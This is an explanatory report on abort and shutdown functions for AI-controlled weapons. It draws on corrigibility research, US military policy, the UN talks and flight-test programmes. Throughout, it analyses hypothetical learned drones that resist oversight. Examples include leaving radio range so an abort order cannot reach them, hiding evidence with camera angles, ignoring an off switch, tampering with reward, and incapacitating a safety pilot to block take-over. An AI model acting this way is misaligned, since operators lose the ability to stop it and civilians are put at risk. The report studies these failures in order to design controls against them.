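Suppose the drone believes that an attack has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the operator and a 30% chance of being worth −20, because people she can see are near the target. Attacking without her is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If she can stop the harmful attacks, the average rises to 7, so the drone has a reason to keep the link open and show her the street. In the four-number example, by contrast, the reward formula values the target at 10 whatever she wants, so her order gives the drone no information and only reduces its reward.

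The drone has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident or as the operator makes more mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time and the drone faces no penalty for bypassing her. At 70% confidence, waiting is still worth 5.7, compared with 1 for attacking at once. But if the drone is more than about 95% sure that she would want the attack, it does better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The same reasoning would lead a confident drone to bypass a tired operator, although its confidence might be what she needed to correct.

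### If the drone's model is wrong

A veto is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, but the off-switch game assumes that the robot's model of what people want is right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what happens when that model is wrong. In the drone example, a sign error could make harming bystanders worth +20 instead of −20. The drone then calculates that the attack is worth either 10 or 20. Both values favor attacking, so the operator's order gives it no information that would change its decision.

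In Carey's example, the robot's reward has a sign error in 10% of cases, and half of those errors lead to a loss of 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever instructions she gives. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot ignores it.

Hard-coding the robot to shut down on command helps. The human can then get 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the states in which the command works, it does so, and the expected loss returns. In the same way, the drone can still leave radio range with a hard constraint in place.

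Carey also tests rewards for shutting down. With a large reward, the robot shuts down even when it is working correctly, so it accomplishes nothing. With utility indifference, a slight net reward or penalty for avoiding shutdown determines whether the robot avoids or accepts it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. This supports the interlock, though an interlock also needs some way to keep the drone in contact.

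### Ranked objectives

Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown without acting to prevent them. Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for it in 2015. The system should shut down when told to, should not prevent people from giving the order, and should not try to cause its own shutdown. Any systems it creates should be corrigible too. Otherwise, the original system should pursue its normal goal.

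In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that a system maximising a single reward can't meet all five requirements in every environment. The proof uses environments where shutting down earns 0 forever, the system can tamper with its reward, and some catastrophic states earn positive reward. If continuing is worth more than 0, the system resists shutdown. If tampering replaces all later rewards with a number more than twice the normal maximum, the system tampers. If a valuable resource lies beyond a catastrophic state, the system passes through that state to reach it.

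The result shows that no one reward works across the whole class of environments, including those with ways of cheating that the designer hasn't considered. A reward can still work for a particular drone. The four-number drone stays and obeys if the designer rewards it for obeying or subtracts more than 2 when it leaves range.

Nayebi's alternative has five separate scores:

1. Deference is +1 if the system waits for human approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
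2. Switch access falls if the system changes the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the system tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact falls if the system changes what it could still achieve on a set of other goals.
5. The task reward lies between −B and B.

The system maximises their weighted sum, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. The proof requires these gaps between the weights:

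α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact score. For the drone, let B be 10, α₅ be 1 and c be 0.5. The weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy all three conditions. Acting without approval changes the deference term by 2 × 73 = 146. The other terms together can change by at most 145 in favour of doing so, so waiting always wins.

Nayebi calls this ranking lexicographic, meaning that no gain on a lower objective can outweigh a loss on a higher one. Because the weights are finite, this holds only because the task reward has a limit. In form, the scheme is a penalty proven to be large enough, like the one in *Safe Value Functions*, and it has the same weakness. If the designer adds a launcher worth 50 without changing the weights, the lower terms could change by up to 225, and the proof no longer guarantees that the drone waits.

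The scores improve on a penalty for overriding mainly by also covering access to the switch and honesty towards the human. A drone with these objectives would lose points for leaving radio range even if it never disobeyed an order. However, the honesty score may not penalize a camera angle that hides the street, because that needn't involve a false statement. Nayebi acknowledges that true messages can omit crucial information and relies on the impact score to prevent irreversible actions that the human hasn't approved. But among the true messages with the lowest impact, the best system picks the one that leads to the highest task reward, given how the human is likely to respond. If the task reward still counts every destroyed target as 10, that is the message most likely to get the attack approved.

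The system also waits for approval before every action, so this is a form of consent and is too slow for missile defence. And approval protects people only if the human pays attention. Nayebi gives an example in which a perfectly corrigible system does harm because its overseer approves every request.

Over many steps, each decision affects later rewards, so the proof also requires the margin in favour of waiting to exceed everything the system could gain afterwards. Raising α₁ by 1 increases that margin by 2, but it increases the possible later gains by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 38 at a discount factor γ of 0.95. Larger weights therefore help only if γ is below 0.5, and with c = 0.5 the three conditions together require γ to be below 0.2. At 0.2, a reward two steps away counts for 4% of its value, which is far too little for flying a drone. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when the discount factor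 is higher, but clipping can also shrink a penalty until it no longer deters, as it did in the Space Invaders experiment.

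## Do military rules require the veto to be inviolable?

US policy does not require an inviolable veto, and it leaves the designer free to use a penalty, a hard constraint or both. The main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so a commander might exercise judgment by choosing when and where to launch a weapon, and then have no further part in the attack.

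The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can override, are one type. The definition therefore also covers weapons that nobody can override after launch, although other provisions call for some means of deactivating them.

### What the directive requires about stopping

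These are the provisions closest to an abort order:

| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions | Whether deactivation has to work during an attack |
| Time and area | The weapon completes attacks within the limits its commander intends, or else stops or asks the operator | How to enforce the limits |
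| "Governable" AI | The ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways | Whether the learned policy may carry out the order itself |
| Operator-supervised weapons | The operator can end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs | How often this may fail |

The limits on time and area matter most when the radio fails. Suppose a commander allows a drone ten minutes in a zone five kilometres wide. When the time runs out, the drone must break off or ask for new instructions, and without a link it can only break off. Until then, it may attack while out of contact. The commander could reduce this risk by choosing a zone with good radio coverage throughout, so that the drone would usually lose contact only if it left the zone.

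"Governable" is one of five ethical principles for AI that the Defense Department adopted in 2020. It covers unintended behaviour, which isn't the usual reason for an abort. A drone about to bomb a target beside a bus may be working as its designers intended. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon fits that case better, because it covers any attack the operator wants to end. That definition also implies a deadline for the abort, which is the moment after which the attack can't be stopped.

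None of this requires the veto to hold with probability one. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not as removing all risk by never engaging targets. That resembles a limit on the probability of violations, with no number specified. A drone trained only with a penalty could meet it if tests showed that the drone overrode the veto rarely enough, while a drone that avoided overrides by never attacking would fail.

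The testing rules do give a separate filter or interlock a practical advantage. After the first round of operational tests, engineers who change the software have to show that they haven't degraded critical safety features. That is harder to show if the policy learns to obey an abort through training, because every retraining could affect that obedience.

Testers also have to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of failure. Reviewers should therefore be concerned about a drone that has learned to lose contact before attacking. But testers would miss the problem if they measured only how the drone responded to orders it received.

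Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns about autonomous weapons. When the directive was released, Breaking Defense quoted a description of it as a set of requirements that doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. That description is accurate and also applies to the stop function. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, so those officials largely decide whether a given veto is strong enough. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

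### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. No published update had been found by early December. Crowell's lawyers thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

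The memorandum requires military AI to be "steerable" and "controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, as designers do with rewards and penalties. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to an abort order backed by a filter. A designer who relied on a penalty alone could argue that sending an abort order is corrective action, but this would hold only if training had taught the system to obey the order.

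Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. A manufacturer could therefore build an abort interlock but not keep control of it. Read literally, the clause also counts against making drones stop when they lose contact, which is the safer default, because an enemy with a jammer could then prevent their use. The updated directive would need to specify which concern takes priority.

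Congress might settle part of the question instead. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, and would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. But the bill doesn't describe what that judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

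### From consent to a veto

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at, without announcing the change. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV revealed the revision in June. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions. It envisions a move to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", and states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it.

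Asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present systems, while the doctrine discusses future ones, so the statement neither contradicts the doctrine nor gives any assurance about later systems. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them.

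If an AI initiates attacks and a human monitors them, the human has at most a veto, and not even that if she can't intervene. The stop function matters more in this arrangement because she loses control over the attack if the abort button breaks, whereas a weapon that needed her consent still could not attack without it.

A faster pace of operations has a similar effect. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to examine an attack and her drones propose one every ten seconds. In ten minutes they propose 60 attacks, and she can examine 20. The other 40 wait if each attack needs her consent, but go ahead if she has only a veto. If she would have stopped 30% of those 40, 12 unwanted attacks take place even though every radio and filter works.

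Replacing an operator's consent with a veto also gives a learned weapon an incentive to avoid her, which it lacks while it needs her approval. The switch therefore requires a rule that the weapon may attack only while its link to her is live, as well as a reliable response to her orders.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Even if her consent were still required, the operator in the example could clear her backlog by approving attacks she hadn't examined.

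The number of weapons per operator is also likely to grow. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and field uncrewed systems on a large scale, and aims to have it operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The UN talks

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. This duty falls on the people conducting the attack, and the protocol doesn't specify how a weapon must respond to them. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

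States have not agreed on anything more specific for autonomous weapons. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

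Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

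The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots would also ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Either ban could affect a learned weapon more than a rule about abort buttons would. An interlock predictably stops the weapon from releasing a bomb while an abort is in force, but it doesn't make the weapon's choice of targets more predictable.

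### Should a weapon ever refuse an order?

Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to fire on prisoners. If a weapon replaces the soldier and carries out every order, that protection disappears. This is the main argument for building a check into the weapon that blocks unlawful attacks, whoever orders them.

The main argument against such a check is that software may not recognise an unlawful attack. It can compare a target's coordinates with a list of hospitals, but judging whether the harm to civilians would be excessive is much harder, and the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such assessments. A built-in check also reflects decisions its designers made in advance, and it offers little protection against a government that removes it.

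The case for obedience is stronger for stop orders. The operator may have information the weapon lacks, and a weapon that has misread the situation would rely on the same misreading to decide whether to obey. Training can also exploit an exception for mistaken orders. If the policy receives a reward of 10 for an attack that falls under the exception, it can increase its total reward by classifying more attacks that way.

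Wrongly refusing an attack order and wrongly refusing a stop order have very different consequences, even when the software is equally accurate. Suppose a check is right 95% of the time and 2% of attack orders are unlawful. Out of 1,000 attack orders, it correctly blocks 19 and wrongly blocks 49, so 49 lawful attacks wait until somebody sorts out the problem. If an equally accurate check decides which stop orders to ignore, and 2% of those orders are mistakes, then out of 1,000 it correctly ignores 19 and wrongly ignores 49, so 49 attacks go ahead that the operator rightly tried to stop.

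A weapon can obey every stop order and still refuse unlawful attacks, because both rules only ever prevent attacks. Under a forbidden-action rule, an abort order and a legal check each add to the list of forbidden actions, but neither forbids holding fire, so the weapon can always satisfy both by not attacking. They would conflict only if the legal check could also require force. For example, a weapon instructed to minimise civilian deaths overall might continue an attack against orders, like the drone that ignored its operator to destroy the enemy transmitter.

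US policy is compatible with this combination. The directive requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits of time and area to stop without an order, unless it gets further input from the operator. The June memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it defines that chain as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective".

Who decides what is lawful remains in dispute. The AI company Anthropic sought a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. The same question applies to a check inside a weapon. If the commander who gave the order can switch the check off, it is only a warning. If nobody can,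 its 49 mistakes go uncorrected. Giving the decision to an officer outside the attack would avoid both problems but add some delay.

### An abort that lets a missile through

Missile defence is the hardest case for unconditional obedience, because people can die if the weapon holds fire. The directive exempts many such weapons from senior review if they engage equipment, not people, to defend crewed platforms and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks. The exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons, so even here a human should be able to stop an engagement.

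Suppose a ship's defence system detects a missile 6,000 m away, approaching at 300 m/s. The operator mistakes it for a friendly aircraft and sends an abort order. If the system aborts, the missile hits the ship 20 seconds after detection.

Letting the system ignore an abort when it is confident that the target is a missile would exempt it from almost every abort order, because it fires only at objects it has already classified as missiles. The exception would even cover aborts that would have saved a friendly aircraft, since the system would have misclassified the aircraft as a missile, perhaps with the same confidence. If a second radar could tell the two apart, the system should show that radar's reading to the operator before she decides.

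Obeying every abort order can still do harm. Suppose that out of ten abort orders, eight protect friendly aircraft and two let missiles through. Obeying all ten is then better than ignoring all ten only if a missile hit is less than four times as bad as shooting down an aircraft. A hit on a ship with 200 people on board could be far more than four times as bad as shooting down an aircraft with two.

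When the threat is severe and no friendly aircraft are nearby, the commander could switch off the veto before the engagement. A rule that a weapon must obey every stop order doesn't imply that every weapon must accept stop orders at all times. Switching off the veto beforehand leaves the decision with an accountable person who knows that the veto is gone. If the weapon instead overrode the veto during an engagement, the operator would still believe that she could stop it.

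The designer can also make mistaken aborts easier to reverse. Suppose the interceptor flies at 600 m/s and must hit the missile at least 1,000 m from the ship. The missile reaches that distance about 16.7 seconds after detection and the interceptor needs 1.7 seconds to get there, so the system can launch as late as 15 seconds after detection. With a two-second delay in the controls, an operator who aborts at five seconds has until 13 seconds to change her mind. She would need a display that counts down to that moment, and an abort that applies only to that object, so that the ship can still defend itself against other missiles.

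Forged abort orders are also more dangerous here than for a bomber, which loses only an attack if it accepts one. On a ship, the operator can sit at a console wired directly to the defence system, so the system doesn't need to accept abort orders by radio.

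## How have military programmes built the stop function?

In military programmes with a public record, engineers have mostly put the stop function outside the learned controller, so it works regardless of what the controller has learned. But they built the recent mechanisms to keep an aircraft from crashing or leaving its airspace. The mechanisms that let a human end a flight or an attack are older, and engineers designed them for hand-written guidance software.

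### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that uses dogfights to study whether pilots can trust AI in combat. Its learned agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the first dogfights in the air between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a human, though officials would not reveal who won. The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

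*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force account, reports that the two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently but never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. It attributes the long-standing ban on machine learning in such systems to high risk and a lack of independent control.

The aircraft could also disengage an agent automatically. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the engineers did not change it for ACE. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every flight therefore counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

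The fact that the switch went unused is weak evidence about whether the agents would obey an order to stop. Kohler describes what the pilots did but gives no count of automatic trips, which could have disengaged an agent without anyone touching the switch. The switch also cut the agent off from the controls, so it did not depend on the agent's obedience.

Having the human on board also removes the radio link, so these flights could not test the main problem with a veto by radio, which is that the agent can fly out of range. Even a pilot on board can be too slow. Kohler reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds.

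The X-62A has other limits as a test of combat conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that it lacked real-world sensors and did not face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The aircraft is due to receive a radar, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), and pilots are still on board during the missile-evasion tests to disengage the AI if needed.

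### What the agents learned and what the aircraft enforced

ACE followed the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held entirely in simulation. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulated arena and the practice opponents (*AlphaDogfight Trials*). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one of the eight finalists, an agent that used reinforcement learning to choose between policies specialised for different parts of a fight. Other entries ranged from hand-written rules to fully learned systems. The winning agent then fought a human pilot.

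The agent won all five matches, but The Washington Times (2024) reported that nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, DARPA's programme manager said that ACE's own simulations also had no rule on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure until the team added one before live flight. In a simulator, a broken wing only ends an episode, so an agent can learn to win with manoeuvres that no real aircraft would survive.

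Pilots' complaints also led to new training rules. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. Its engineers limited the agent's closing speed according to its distance from the opponent, and the company claims that precision and safety improved immediately.

Shield AI also lists "knock-it-off" criteria, such as dropping below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. "Knock it off" is the call that ends a practice fight, so it is the closest thing in these flights to an abort order. The company aimed for "near-zero" safety violations, which suggests that it accepted a low rate of violations instead of setting a hard constraint.

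| Rule | In the agent's training | Outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do not overload the structure | Added before live flight | Safety trips |
| Match closing speed to distance | Added after pilots complained | No mechanism described |
| Keep minimum altitude and separation | Not specified | Grounds for stopping the fight |
| Give up control to the safety pilot | Unnecessary | Independent switch |

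The safety trips probably did little to keep the jets apart. In a hazard analysis that considered the same aircraft, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues give airspeed, roll, load and the angle of the control surfaces as examples of what such a system monitors. These all describe the test aircraft alone, so separation seems to have depended on training, the rules of the test and the pilots.

James Valpiani, then commandant of the school, told Defense One that trust in ACE meant achieving the aim of a fight while complying with well-codified norms for flying. Engineers can only measure this compliance for one version of an agent at a time, and the versions changed quickly. Engineers loaded new software while the jet waited to take off and switched between versions in the air. One version's record from a flight was therefore limited evidence about the next version, but the safety trips stayed the same.

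### Guardrails on the X-62A

A safety trip ends the test, which is drastic when the violation it prevents is small. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tried their gentler blending filter, Guardrails, on the same aircraft. Guardrails needs a model of the aircraft's motion, a set of limits and a backup manoeuvre that returns the aircraft to a safe condition.

The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction was shorter. Turning round keeps the aircraft from crossing a geofence, and holding altitude keeps it between a floor and a ceiling. In a level turn with bank angle φ, the load is 1/cos φ times normal gravity and the radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is speed and g is gravitational acceleration. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the crew would feel 2 g, and the turn would have a radius of about 2,350 m and take 37 seconds.

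Guardrails works in three steps:

1. It simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's current state.
2. It calculates a margin, h, from how close the simulated turn comes to breaking a limit. The margin is zero if the turn only just succeeds.
3. It sets the backup's share of the control, λ, to e^(−βh), where β is a positive number the designers choose. If h is negative, λ is 1.

The command sent to the aircraft is then

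(1 − λ) × (pilot's command) + λ × (backup command)

If h is measured in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup's share is under 1% with ten seconds of margin, so the pilot would hardly notice it. The share rises to 37% with two seconds of margin and 100% with none.

The team flew fourteen test scenarios over five flights, and the pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. These are the main tests that Singletary and colleagues describe:

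| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g | The load went over the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bobbed up and down near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew alongside it |
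| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at the fence with the nose pointing about five degrees down | The aircraft banked away and pulled up |
| Geofence, altitude and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | The fence and floor held, with slight excesses of load |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the fourteen scenarios, but that figure includes tests in which the load briefly exceeded its limit. They had limited the commanded load, but the real aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than their model assumed. They could have avoided the excess by setting the command limit slightly below 4 g. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and left out wind, so the mathematical guarantee applied to a simpler aircraft than the one they flew.

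The bobbing occurred because, as λ rose and fell, control shifted rapidly between the pilot, who was pushing towards the limit, and the backup, which was pushing away. A steeper increase in λ would have reduced the movement, but the team deliberately let the pilot keep some control near the limits. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1.

That choice makes sense for a human pilot but not for a learned policy after an abort order, because part of each command would still come from the policy the operator was trying to stop. A filter also cannot blend a command to release a bomb, because a bomb cannot be partly released. A drone that used Guardrails during its approach would still need a latched switch to respond to the abort order.

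In these flights, the filter enforced flight limits on a human pilot. The flights did not test an abort order, and no learned agent was flying. They were still a demanding test of the filter, because the pilots knew the limits and approached them from several directions. But a training algorithm can try millions of variations and might exploit an error in the model that a pilot would never find. An independent repeat would also be valuable, because Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

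*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a system closer to a learned weapon. It placed a filter over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to fly the X-62A, but only in simulation.

In one of the Guardrails tests, the pilot ended the experiment by disengaging the filter that restricted the pilot's commands. That is sensible for a test aircraft, but a weapon's policy must have no access to the switch that turns off its filter.

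### Automatic ground collision avoidance

F-16s in ordinary service already carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can take control from the pilot. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary and colleagues describe hitting the ground as the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, partly because hard turns can make pilots disoriented or unconscious. Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft's collision avoidance had saved a number of lives.

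The developers of Auto GCAS required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues quote the first requirement, that an automatic recovery must not harm the "pilot, aircraft, or components".

Auto GCAS ranks avoiding collisions last among its priorities because almost all low flying is intentional, and a pilot whose aircraft kept pulling up during attack runs would switch the system off, leaving no protection in a real emergency. The system therefore waits until nearly the last moment at which a recovery can succeed. For example, once its wings are level, a jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses roughly 140 m while pulling out at 5 g. Starting the recovery two seconds earlier would add 200 m of clearance but would also interrupt many dives that the pilot had under control.

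An abort order needs a different ranking from the one Auto GCAS uses. Auto GCAS must infer from the flight path that the pilot needs help, and it can be wrong. An operator who sends an abort order has already decided, so the software need not weigh obedience against interference with the attack. The Auto GCAS ranking better suits a filter that slows a drone before any order arrives, because that filter also interferes with many attacks nobody wants to stop.

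An F-16 pilot can cancel a recovery started by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The operator of an armed drone should likewise have final authority over its learned policy.

### Learned satellites and a learned wingman

The Air Force Research Laboratory has designed stop functions for learned controllers. In its satellite programme, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues let the human supervisor choose which trained policy to run, set the limits that the filter enforces, or send scripted commands that replace the policy's own. The scripted commands are the closest to an abort order, and they work without the policy being trained to obey them.

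The programme tested its algorithms on a hypothetical mission in simulation and used small drones in place of satellites in the laboratory. It left studies of human operators for later, so it did not establish whether a supervisor would notice a problem in time.

The laboratory's hazard analysis of a learned wingman describes how a safety pilot takes over the aircraft. A neural network generates commands, and a filter corrects any that would take the aircraft across a geofence or too close to the lead aircraft. A control selector then passes on either these commands or those that the safety pilot continuously supplies. To take over, the pilot signals an envelope monitor, which also checks the flight limits, and the monitor switches the selector to the pilot's commands.

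A take-over therefore bypasses the network and the filter, but a fault in the monitor could block it. The appendix to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* requires a faulty monitor to switch control to the pilot. The selector must do the same if it develops a fault or receives nothing from the filter. The appendix also suggests two to four redundant paths for the pilot's commands.

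All these defaults rely on a person in the cockpit, but an uncrewed drone that has lost its link has nobody on board to take control. For missing data, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list contingency plans such as holding course, circling or returning to base, but acknowledge that choosing one for each case is difficult. Their test would also take place in uncontested airspace, where nobody would be trying to cause the failure.

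The analysis divides the rules between the filter and training. The filter enforces separation and the geofence. Training handles "soft" rules, which are desirable but which nothing strictly enforces in flight:

- Within 500 feet of the lead aircraft, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail.
- At that distance it should also stay no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see it.
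- Between 100 and 300 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second.
- It should keep out of the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind the engine.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues explain that many such risks grow with time. Crossing the jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. A penalty for each second suits this kind of risk better than it suits an abort order, because overriding the order even once can kill people.

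The rule about staying no higher than the lead also affects the take-over, because the safety pilot relies partly on the view out of the window to decide when to intervene. The network may fly the aircraft in a way that loses that view if doing so earns more reward elsewhere. The drone's operator had the same kind of problem when the camera angle hid the street. A rule that preserves the human's view should be a hard constraint wherever engineers can enforce one.

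The appendix also considers a safety pilot who can no longer react, for example because the network stays within every safety limit but manoeuvres so hard that the physical strain impairs the pilot. The remedy is for the pilot to end the test at any sign of impairment. Such impairment could happen by accident, but training could make it more likely. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues suggest ending a training episode when the aircraft hits a safety trip, which teaches the network to avoid the limits. If designers also ended episodes whenever the pilot took over, and the network lost reward as a result, it could learn to prevent take-overs, for example by turning hard enough to impair the pilot.

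### Flight termination on test ranges

Rockets and test missiles have long carried a stop function that bypasses the main controller. If one veers off course, a range safety officer sends a radio command, and a flight termination system shuts down the engine or breaks up the vehicle. The system has its own receivers, antennas and batteries, usually in duplicate, so it can work even if the guidance computer has failed. The officer normally sends an arming command before the termination command, which makes an accidental termination less likely.

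US rules for commercial launches generally require the stop function to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Engineers would need about 3,000 consecutive successes to demonstrate this by trials alone, the same number as for testing a frozen policy's response to abort orders. They can demonstrate it with far fewer full tests by duplicating simple parts and testing each one separately. If one receiver chain fails once in 50 attempts, two independent chains both fail only once in 2,500. Engineers can't split a neural network into parts and test them separately, which is a strong reason to keep the stop function out of it.

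Even a termination system that works can take effect late. On the first full Starship launch, in April 2023, an automatic system fired its explosive charges, but the rocket broke up only about 40 seconds later. For an abort order, that time would count towards the delay d between the operator's command and its effect.

Some termination systems also activate automatically when they lose the command signal. On a test range, this destroys one vehicle to protect the public. In combat, an enemy could destroy a whole fleet by jamming the signal, and an armed drone that broke up over a town could kill the people the operator wanted to protect. The useful part for a weapon is the separate receiver, which could control an interlock on the bomb rack.

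### Wave-off in loitering munitions

A wave-off is an abort order given late in an attack. The term comes from aircraft carriers, where a signal officer tells an approaching pilot to climb away instead of landing. The operator of a loitering munition watches video from its nose and can break off the dive, and the munition then climbs and resumes circling. AeroVironment advertises this feature for its Switchblade, and Israel Aerospace Industries advertises it for its Harop. The manufacturers' claims don't show how often a wave-off succeeds in combat.

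An operator has little time to wave off a munition. Suppose it dives at 45 m/s, can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s² and has to miss its target by 20 m. The turn takes two seconds. If the operator needs one second to react and the link adds half a second, the munition travels about 160 m in those three and a half seconds. If a bus comes into view when the munition is closer than that, the operator cannot divert the munition in time.

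The link is also likely to fail at this stage, because a diving munition drops behind trees, buildings and hills. Makers of small attack drones have responded with software that locks on to a target and completes the attack without a link. This makes a hit more likely, but it removes the operator's veto in the last seconds, when she has the clearest view of the target.

Flight termination doesn't need the main controller, but a wave-off needs something to steer the munition away. If a learned policy guides the dive, a separate backup controller with a latched switch would have to do the steering.

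Being able to attack again also changes what a learned system gains by avoiding orders. In the four-number example, the drone earned nothing after breaking off, so leaving radio range (9) beat staying and obeying (7). Suppose instead that it can find a new target worth 10 after each abort, at a cost of 2 for the extra time, and that the operator stops 30% of these attacks too. If V is the expected return from staying and obeying, then

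V = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (V − 2)

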